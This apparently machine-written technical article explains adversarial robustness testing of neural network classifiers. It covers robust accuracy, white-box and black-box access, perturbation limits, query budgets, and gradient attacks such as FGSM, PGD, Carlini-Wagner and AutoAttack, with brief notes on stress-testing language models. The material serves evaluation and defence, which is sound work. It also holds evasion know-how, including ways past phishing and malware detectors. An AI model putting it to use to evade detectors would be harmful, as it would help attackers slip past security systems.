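# Black-box and white-box adversarial robustness testing of a single neural network, and its limits inside larger systems

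## What a robustness test measures and what access it assumes

An adversarial robustness test looks for small, deliberate changes to an input that make a trained neural network give a wrong output. Most of the networks tested are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph, an email or a program file, score each of a fixed set of classes, and return the class with the highest score. Ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, is the share of right answers on unaltered inputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives a typical case. An image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. An attack then shifts each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to see, and the classifier picks a wrong class.

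The problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers, by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently arrived at the modern method, which expresses the attacker's aim as a function of the input and uses gradients to optimise it. Szegedy's group, which coined the term "adversarial example", searched for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would move an image into a class of the attacker's choice, and found such changes for deep image classifiers. Biggio's group attacked two-class detectors (malicious or benign) and pushed the detector's score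 as far as possible in the wrong direction, so that the detector would be confidently mistaken. Both methods needed access to the inside of the classifier.

### From one input to robust accuracy

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct class. The tester fixes a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, the largest change the test allows, and a norm to measure it with. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the size of a change is the largest change to any single input value; under the $\ell_2$ norm it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The allowed inputs around $x$ are then

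$$N_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\},$$

and an adversarial example is any $x'$ in $N_\epsilon(x)$ with $f(x') \ne y$. This is essentially the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use, and it rests on the premise that a change this small leaves the true class alone. A robin with every pixel nudged by 4 is still a robin, so $y$ is still the right answer.

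Definitions of an adversarial example differ slightly. Some count $x'$ only if the network classified the original $x$ correctly, while others count any $x'$ whose class differs from the one the network gave $x$. The NIST glossary has a looser definition, which covers any modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave and doesn't mention the size of the change. A test still needs a size limit, because without one a tester could turn the picture of the robin into a picture of a lorry and count the new classification as a success.

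For a single input, the margin shows how close the network is to an error. Write $z_j(x')$ for the score of class $j$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x') = z_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x').$$

The network misclassifies $x'$ when the margin is negative, so testing one input means checking whether the smallest margin in $N_\epsilon(x)$ is negative. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formulates its attacks this way. It computes the margin from the network's raw scores (logits) rather than its probabilities, because logits respond more linearly to changes in the input and are easier to optimise.

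Robust accuracy extends this to a test set of $n$ inputs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x') = y_i].$$

The bracket is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum over the neighbourhood, a single change that makes the network wrong sets that input's contribution to 0. Carlini and colleagues also describe a second common measure, the average distance from a test input to its nearest adversarial example. An input counts towards robust accuracy at limit $\epsilon$ exactly when its nearest adversarial example is farther away than $\epsilon$.

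The quantity is hard to obtain because it is a minimum. A few hundred random samples give a decent estimate of an average but very little information about a worst case. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart. The tester also cannot test every allowed image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may change by up to 8 whole steps in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ allowed images, a number with 3,780 digits.

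### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In practice the tester runs an attack, a procedure that proposes some $x'$ in $N_\epsilon(x)$ for each test input $x$. If $f(x') \ne y$, the fault is proven, because anyone can measure the change, run the network on $x'$ and see the wrong class. If $f(x') = y$, the tester has shown only that this $x'$ is harmless, and the network may still misclassify other inputs in the neighbourhood.

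The share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those 900. Accuracy under attack is 60%, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better attack might lower the figure to 20% or to zero. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, which no finite list of failed attacks can establish. A lower bound, called certified accuracy, requires a mathematical proof for each input.

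The gap between the bound and the true value can be very large. Uesato and colleagues took five published defences, measured accuracy under the kind of attack the original papers had used, and then attacked them again with stronger methods. One defence, which cleans images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy to less than 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 pixel scale. A denoising defence for the larger ImageNet photographs fell from 75% to 0% at $\epsilon = 2$. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, was the exception. Its earlier figure was 47%, and under the stronger attack they could report only "below 47%". The networks were the same in both measurements, but the first attacks had missed adversarial examples that already existed.

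Some of this shortfall comes from what attacks optimise. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives an optimiser no useful gradient, so many attacks maximise a smooth loss that lies above the error count. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the input with the highest such loss need not be an error, so it is predictable before running these attacks that they will tend to overestimate robustness. Suppose a network has three classes, and one allowed change to an input gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each, while another change gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.55. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is 0.92 for the first change and 0.80 for the second. An attack that maximises this loss selects the first change, even though only the second makes the network wrong. An attack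 that minimises the correct class's margin over its strongest rival selects the second.

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues define the rate as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which leaves open what belongs in the total. For the 1,000 images, the rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%, if the tester attacks only images the network first got right, and 40% if the 100 original mistakes also count as successes. Subtracting these rates from one gives 67% and 60%, but only the 60% is accuracy under attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives a similar upper bound for language models that return a discrete decision. Under the thesis's assumptions, one minus the success rate of a fixed family of attacks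 approaches an upper bound on robustness as the sample grows.

### The access ladder

How good an attack can be depends heavily on what the tester can see. The table lists the usual kinds of access from most to least, with their NIST taxonomy terms.

| What the tester has | NIST's term | What an attack can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, parameters and gradients | White-box | Compute how each input value affects the margin, and change the input accordingly |
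| Architecture or training data, but not the parameters | Grey-box | Train a similar network and attack that |
| The target's score for every class | Black-box, score-based | Estimate from the scores which changes lower the margin |
| The target's final label only | Black-box, decision-based | Search along the boundary where the label flips |
| No queries to the target | Black-box, by transfer | Build adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network the tester controls, and hope they carry over |

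The second row doesn't fit neatly on the ladder because it describes what the tester knows about the target, while the three rows below it describe what the target returns. A tester may well know the architecture and also receive scores. The other rows do nest, because a tester with the scores can read off the label, and one with the parameters can compute both.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the machine learning system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). Their black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system and may or may not be able to query it. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Read strictly, these definitions make a tester who has every weight of the network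 but not its training data a grey-box tester. But when they discuss white-box attacks on deployed classifiers, they require only knowledge of the architecture and parameters.

Other papers define white-box and black-box access differently. Guo and colleagues call access to the architecture and parameters white-box, and access to similar training data without the weights grey-box. Carlini and colleagues use only the terms white-box and black-box, and list access to the training data as one degree of black-box access. They also expect a white-box attacker to know the defence, including its algorithm, but allow small secrets such as random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input. The term "transfer" also varies in meaning, since some attackers train their surrogate on the target's answers, which requires queries, and others never query the target.

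Classifying robustness tests by what the attack uses helps readers interpret the results. A white-box test uses the target's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box test uses only its outputs or a surrogate model. The term "black-box" covers both a tester who sent a hundred thousand queries and read every score and one who sent none, so a result means little unless the report specifies the level of access.

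White-box and black-box testing have different meanings in software engineering. In white-box testing, the tester reads the source code and picks inputs so that each statement, branch or path runs at least once. Black-box tests are based on the requirements, without regard to the code. The two methods complement each other, and code coverage gives white-box testing a natural stopping point. Coverage is of little use for a typical image classifier, because its code is a fixed sequence of arithmetic and a single photograph runs all of it. The network's learned behavior is determined by its parameters. A white-box robustness test therefore uses the network's internals to guide a search for the worst input, and no coverage figure shows when that search is complete.

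A white-box attacker has all the access a black-box attacker has, so, as Carlini and colleagues put it, robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. The failure of one white-box attack does not imply that black-box attacks will also fail, because that attack may have failed for reasons other than the network's robustness.

### Five assumptions

The formula for robust accuracy includes only a network, a set of allowed inputs and a failure criterion. Using the result to measure how a deployed network will fare under attack requires five assumptions about the setting.

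1. The submitted input reaches the network unchanged. The $x'$ that the tester chose is the $x'$ that $f$ receives, value for value. Carlini and colleagues describe direct access to the model's input as a common and often implicit assumption of the field.
2. Each answer is independent of earlier queries. The formula treats $f$ as a fixed function, so the thousandth query gets the answer it would have got as the first, whoever sends it.
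3. The tested copy is the deployed copy. The network on the test bench has the same parameters as the one in service, stored at the same numerical precision.
4. The attacker stays within the stated perturbation limit. The minimum runs over $N_\epsilon(x)$ and takes no account of inputs outside it.
5. A wrong output is the harm. The test counts $f(x') \ne y$ as the failure and $f(x') = y$ as the success, whatever happens after the network has answered.

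## Choosing the access level, the perturbation limit and the sample

The right access level depends on what the tester wants to know. In a white-box test, the tester looks for the worst output that any allowed change can produce. In a black-box test, the tester estimates what an outsider could achieve with a given level of access, number of queries and amount of time. Suppose a network classifies 45% of test images correctly under a white-box attack and 70% under a black-box attack limited to 1,000 label-only queries. Its robust accuracy is at most 45%, and the 70% applies only to an outsider using that one method and 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues also tie the choice to the purpose of the test, since someone protecting a particular spam filter from senders who can't see inside it needs a very different evaluation from someone measuring the worst case of a self-driving car's vision.

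### The case for white-box testing

Keeping a network's details secret protects it only weakly. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except a small key. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out from queries. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A network's parameters do poorly on the first condition, because replacing them means training a new network. Parameters can also become public through a leak or an open release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example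 of a leaked model and the language model Llama 2 as one whose developer released it openly.

Their main argument is that the search is more efficient with white-box access. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the margin with respect to all 3,072 input values. A tester who sees only the scores and changes one value at a time needs 3,072 extra queries to approximate those derivatives. Other methods estimate the gradient from scores with fewer queries, but white-box access supplies it directly. Many transfer attacks also need gradients, which they take from the surrogate. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that outsiders can only query. They acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models. Gradient methods tend to produce gibberish prompts there,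 while other methods produce readable ones, so a tester who used only one kind of method would probably miss failures that the other kind would find.

Developers have reasons to refuse such access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, arguing that it carries less risk and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor submitted, and an auditor without gradients may never submit the inputs that make the system fail. To reduce the risk of deeper access, Casper and colleagues propose that developers run the auditors' gradient computations on their own servers, through an interface that never releases the parameters, or host the auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host inspectors. They admit that nobody yet knows how to make such an interface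 both flexible and secure, since some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

### The case against treating it as realistic

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for gradient-based attacks outside the laboratory and found very little. In August 2022, searches of the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The researchers also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real companies' web pages. The detector relies on image classifiers, and in July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of the screenshots to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks, including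 a restyled company name in 25, a blurred logo in 23 and cropping in 20, and some pages combined several.

White-box access is also rare. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that third parties could access the inputs, with or without the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders attacking a network intrusion detector have no gradients and no intended way to query it, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

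This evidence is weaker than it looks. The phishing sample came only from pages the detector was unsure about, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. A finished image also doesn't show how it was made. In the slides of a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. The 4.1% covers only access that companies grant on purpose, not leaks, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger.

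Attackers' habits don't show how the network performs in the worst case. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats an attacker without gradients as running much the same search but picking candidate changes at random. On that view, gradients affect how soon an attacker finds an adversarial example, not whether one exists. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

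The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues say it is appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and object mainly to ignoring the cost of attacks and defences. Testers therefore need a white-box test to support a claim that a network is robust. If they want to forecast how often a particular outsider will succeed, they need a black-box test with that outsider's access, because a white-box test would probably overestimate the success rate.

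### The norm and the limit

On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier, the conventional limit is 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$. The pixel values are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, so an attack may move every colour value by up to about 3% of its range. A common $\ell_2$ limit on the same images is 0.5. These limits allow quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of

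$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. But an attack under the $\ell_2$ limit may spend the whole 0.5 on a single value and move it by 127 of the 255 steps, nearly sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. Neither set of allowed images contains the other. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) accordingly warns that a defence with a claim under $\ell_\infty$ has no claim under $\ell_2$ at any limit.

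The same $\ell_2$ limit also allows a smaller change per pixel value in a larger image. Spread evenly, a length of 0.5 changes each value by 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but by only a third of 1/255 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Testers can also apply a limit at the wrong scale, because many networks first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 and the tester applies the 8/255 limit after the division, the attack can change the original image by only 2/255, and the network looks more robust than it is.

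Testers mostly use a limit of 8/255 because earlier testers did. Nothing about a photograph makes a change of 8 steps acceptable and 9 excessive. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022), for example, takes both 8/255 and 0.5 from the earlier benchmark RobustBench. Athalye and Carlini used 4/255 for the defences they attacked. A shared limit is worth keeping because it makes results comparable, but the choice of limit can change which network ranks as more robust. Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, and network B has 55% and 45%. Then A is more robust at 4/255 and B at 8/255. Reporting accuracy over a range of limits avoids the problem, as *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) does for $\ell_2$.

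If the test is meant to represent a real attacker, the perturbation limit should be based on what that attacker can change. Carlini and colleagues suggest $\ell_0$, the number of altered values, for inputs made of yes-or-no features, and point out that a malware author can change any amount of a file as long as the program still works. They defend the use of $\ell_p$ norms, the family that includes $\ell_0$, because a network that fails under such a norm will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too, although robustness under the norm doesn't imply robustness to those attacks.

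### Which errors count

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs the wrong class the tester chose. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so at the same perturbation limit the true untargeted success rate is at least as high as the targeted one. The formula for robust accuracy counts any error, so it calls for untargeted attacks. A tester may still run a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and count any success, because nine separate searches sometimes find an error that a single untargeted search misses.

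Some errors don't matter to the defender. Carlini and colleagues note that a malware detector's defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, not about benign programs flagged as malicious. The tester should then attack only malicious files and state this restriction in the name of the result, because it isn't robust accuracy over the whole test set.

### A fixed limit or the smallest change

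A fixed-limit attack looks for an error anywhere inside $N_\epsilon(x)$ and uses the whole allowance if that helps. A smallest-change attack looks for the nearest error and returns its distance. The best-known attacks of the second kind, by Carlini and Wagner, minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a term that rewards misclassification, and find a suitable weight by binary search. If $\hat d_i$ is the distance found for input $i$ (zero if the network was wrong to begin with, infinite if the attack found nothing), then

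$$\hat R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\hat d_i > \epsilon]$$

gives accuracy under attack at every limit from a single run. The true nearest error may be closer than the one the attack found but never farther, so $\hat R(\epsilon)$ is again an upper bound on robust accuracy.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the usual conversion to a fixed-limit test, which is to reject every example outside the limit. This can overstate the network's robustness. If the attack stops at 8.3/255 but another adversarial example exists at 7.9/255, the image counts as correctly classified at 8/255. A fixed-limit attack searches only within the chosen limit, so it is the better choice when the report will give one figure at one $\epsilon$.

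The average distance to the nearest error is a poor summary of robustness. If one network's nearest errors all lie 6 steps away, and another has half at 1 step and half at 11, both average 6. At a limit of 4 steps, the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At 8 steps, the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. A curve of robust accuracy at each limit is more useful, and an attack that returns distances already provides the data to plot it.

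### The budget

Two attacks are comparable only if the tester knows how much work each did. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) illustrates typical settings for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its white-box attack takes 20 gradient steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. One of its black-box attacks gets 5,000 queries, and another makes 100 updates with 256 samples each, or 25,600 samples per image. These amounts are customary, but nothing shows that they make the attacks equally strong. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on new gradient attacks report beating earlier ones but allow different numbers of forward and backward passes, which biases the comparison. For black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, want testers to also count the time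 the attack runs on the attacker's own computer.

Query counts can also be a poor measure of human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors that returned scores. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries had two people and finished after 42 days, having waited to see how rivals did, while the team with 608 queries was one person who finished in 12 days. The 9,982 queries probably came from a script that needed little human work.

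A test that simulates a real outside attacker should use a query budget that matches what the deployed service allows. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 black-box attacks in their comparison needed. So a budget of 1,000 queries, though common in research, matches few of the deployments they surveyed. Live services may also be harder to attack than research copies. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites reports of success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds the attacks less effective against commercial cloud services.

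### The sample

Attacks are slow, so testers often run them on a subset of the test images. If $n$ images are a random sample and a share $p$ of them survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, where the margin is widest, 1,000 images give ±3.1 percentage points and 10,000 give ±1.0, so testing ten times as many images cuts the margin by a factor of about three. The approximation breaks down near 0% and 100%. If all 1,000 images survive, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true share could be as low as about 99.7%.

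Suppose that network A scores 50.5% and network B 50.0%, each on its own random 1,000 images. The margin for the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times the margin for one network, or ±4.4 points, which is much larger than the half-point lead. Reducing the margin to half a point with separate samples would take about 77,000 images per network.

Using the same images for both networks helps, because only the images on which they differ affect the comparison. Say that A alone survives on 50 images and B alone on 45. The lead is still half a point, five images in all, and its margin is now

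$$\pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{50+45}}{1000} \approx \pm 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

Two equally robust networks that differed on 95 images would produce a split at least this uneven about two-thirds of the time. With the same proportions on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the margin is ±0.6 points, which is still too wide to separate the two networks. The full-set result would show that A survived this attack on more of these particular images, but the margin matters for any claim that A is more robust on photographs of this kind.

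The formula also assumes that each image's result is independent of the others, which isn't always true. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes an add-on meant to make adversarially trained networks more robust. It classifies each image partly by reference points computed from the whole batch, so the result for one image can depend on which other images are in the batch. A tester therefore has to fix the batches and repeat the test with different batches.

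No sample size makes up for a weak attack. If the denoising defence that Uesato's group later broke had been tested on a million images with the attack originally used to evaluate it, its score would have had a tiny margin of error but would still have been inflated.

### What to fix in writing before the first attack

A tester who picks the limit or the images after seeing results can, without meaning to, pick the ones that suit the network. The plan should therefore state:

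- the question, and whether the answer is meant as a worst case or as a forecast for a particular outsider;
- the exact network, including its parameters, numerical precision and any defence around it;
- what the attacker sees and knows, and which secrets the defender keeps and could replace;
- the norm, the limit or range of limits, and the pixel scale on which they apply;
- which errors count, and whether images that the network got wrong before the attack stay in the total;
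- the number of gradient steps, restarts and queries, and the running time;
- how many images, how the tester draws them, and how large a difference between two networks will count as real.

The tester should not fix the choice of attacks in advance. Carlini and colleagues insist on attacks designed for the particular defence, and a tester can rarely design those before seeing how the standard ones fail. For the same reason, the compute budget of a white-box test should be a minimum, to be exceeded if the attack is still finding new errors when the budget runs out. The query budget of a black-box test is a maximum, because it is part of what defines the outside attacker being modelled.

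## White-box tests: following the network's gradients

A white-box attack uses the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, which is the rate at which the margin changes as each input value changes. The tester computes it by backpropagation, which developers also use to train the network, but here the parameters stay fixed and the input changes. The best way to use the gradient depends on the norm, as a small worked example shows.

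### A linear margin worked by hand

Suppose an input has three values and the margin is a weighted sum of them, $m(x) = w \cdot x$, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.4)$. The margin is $0.6 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.30$, which is positive, so the network classifies the input correctly. Because the margin is linear, its gradient is $w$ at every input.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, each value may move by 0.1 whatever the others do. The best attack moves all three by the full amount, each against the sign of its weight, to $x' = (0.2, 0.6, 0.3)$. The margin falls by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1 = 3.5$:

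$$0.30 - 0.1 \times 3.5 = -0.05.$$

The network now makes an error. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.1, the three values share one allowance of length, and the best attack spends most of it where the weight is largest, by moving in the direction $-w$. The margin falls by 0.1 times the Euclidean length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{5.25} \approx 2.29$:

$$0.30 - 0.1 \times 2.29 \approx 0.071.$$

The answer does not change. By the same arithmetic, the distance to the nearest error is $0.30/3.5 \approx 0.086$ under $\ell_\infty$ and $0.30/2.29 \approx 0.131$ under $\ell_2$.

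The more values an input has, the stronger the $\ell_\infty$ attack is compared with random noise of the same size. For example, a linear margin on a CIFAR-10 image might have 3,072 weights of size 0.01. Moving every input value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.017.

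### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), treats the network as if it were linear. It computes one gradient and moves every value by the full limit:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Here $L$ is a loss that rises as the network does worse, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The attack then clips any pixel values outside the valid range. With $L = -m$, the attack makes the same $\ell_\infty$ move as in the worked example.

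In real networks, the margin is a curved function of the input, so the gradient at $x$ may poorly predict the margin at a distance of $\epsilon$. Suppose that changing one input value by $\delta$ gives a margin of $0.15 - 8\delta + 80\delta^2$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. FGSM jumps to $\delta = 0.1$, where the margin is 0.15 again, and finds no adversarial example. Two steps of 0.025, with the gradient recomputed before each, reach $\delta = 0.05$, where the margin is −0.05.

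Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Madry and colleagues (2018), made it the standard attack for both testing and adversarial training. Its $\ell_\infty$ form is

$$x_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $P$ projects the result back onto the allowed set. Under $\ell_\infty$, projecting means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Under $\ell_2$, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$.

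PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a point with higher loss exists elsewhere in the allowed set. Testers therefore run it several times, each from a random point in the set, and count an image as an error if any run succeeds. If each run had an independent 5% chance of succeeding on some image, the chance of at least one success would be 40% with ten runs and 92% with fifty.

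The tester must still choose the step size. At a limit of 8/255, the allowed range for each pixel value is 16/255 wide, so crossing it takes eight steps of 2/255. With much smaller steps, the attack may reach its step limit before it reaches an error, while much larger steps keep jumping over narrow regions where the network makes errors.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The loss matters as much as the steps. Writing $p_j$ for the probability the network gives class $j$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

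$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y).$$

Each term in the loss gradient is the direction that raises a wrong class's score relative to the correct one's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. When the network is very confident in the correct class, all these weights are tiny, and computer arithmetic may round them to zero. A sign step uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but it can't change the input when the gradient is exactly zero.

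Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), avoided this by working with the raw scores. For an untargeted $\ell_2$ attack, the weighted minimisation described earlier is

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(m(x+\delta), -\kappa\big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling once the margin reaches zero, so the optimiser can then reduce the loss only by shrinking the change. With a larger $\kappa$, the term keeps falling until the network is wrong by a wider margin. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$ and optimises $v$, which can take any value.

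This attack is slow because it searches for the weight $c$, and each candidate needs its own optimisation run. When testers need a result at only one limit, they often keep the margin term and maximise $-m$ with PGD. This also removes the mismatch between cross-entropy and actual errors described earlier.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein (2020), removes the choice of step size. It uses a form of momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one. Under $\ell_\infty$, one iteration is

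$$u_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + \eta_t \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big),$$

$$x_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + 0.75\,(u_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. In a run of 100 iterations, the attack reviews its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

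- the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint;
- the attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, it goes back to the best point it has found. Large early steps explore the allowed set, and small later ones refine the best candidate. The checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations, so the tester sets only that number.

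Croce and Hein also designed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ be the three highest scores. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x', y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the margin. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, which a developer can change without changing any classification. For a correct top class and scores of 8, 5 and 2, DLR is $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, but it raises the margin from 3 to 300 and reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.05 to a value the computer stores as zero. The larger margin doesn't affect a sign step, but it does change the balance between margin and distance in the Carlini-Wagner sum. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't test a detector that only separates malicious from benign.

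### FAB

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also by Croce and Hein, looks for the nearest error and needs no step size either. At the current point $x_t$, it treats the margin over each wrong class $j$, $m_j = z_y - z_j$, as linear, and estimates the distance to the boundary with that class:

$$d_j = \frac{|m_j(x_t)|}{\|\nabla_x m_j(x_t)\|_q},$$

with $q = 1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and $q = 2$ for an $\ell_2$ attack. This is the calculation that gave 0.086 and 0.131 in the worked example. FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and moves slightly past it, while leaning back towards the original image so that the total change stays small. If the network misclassifies the new point, FAB records its distance, moves a tenth of the way back to the original, and continues from there in search of a closer error.

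Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so FAB is also indifferent to their scale.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines these methods. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with DLR, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores. In the current standard version, APGD with DLR and FAB each target nine wrong classes in turn. The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

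The tester supplies the network, the images, the norm and the limit. Everything else is fixed in advance or adjusts automatically during the run, so two laboratories that test the same network should get nearly the same figure, and nobody can weaken the test by choosing a bad step size. The attacks also fail for different reasons. A network whose probabilities round to one can resist the cross-entropy attack but still be vulnerable to the DLR attack, and Square Attack doesn't need gradients.

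Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from published papers on defences. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Some defences had almost no robustness left. The CIFAR-10 table in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), includes four published defences with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

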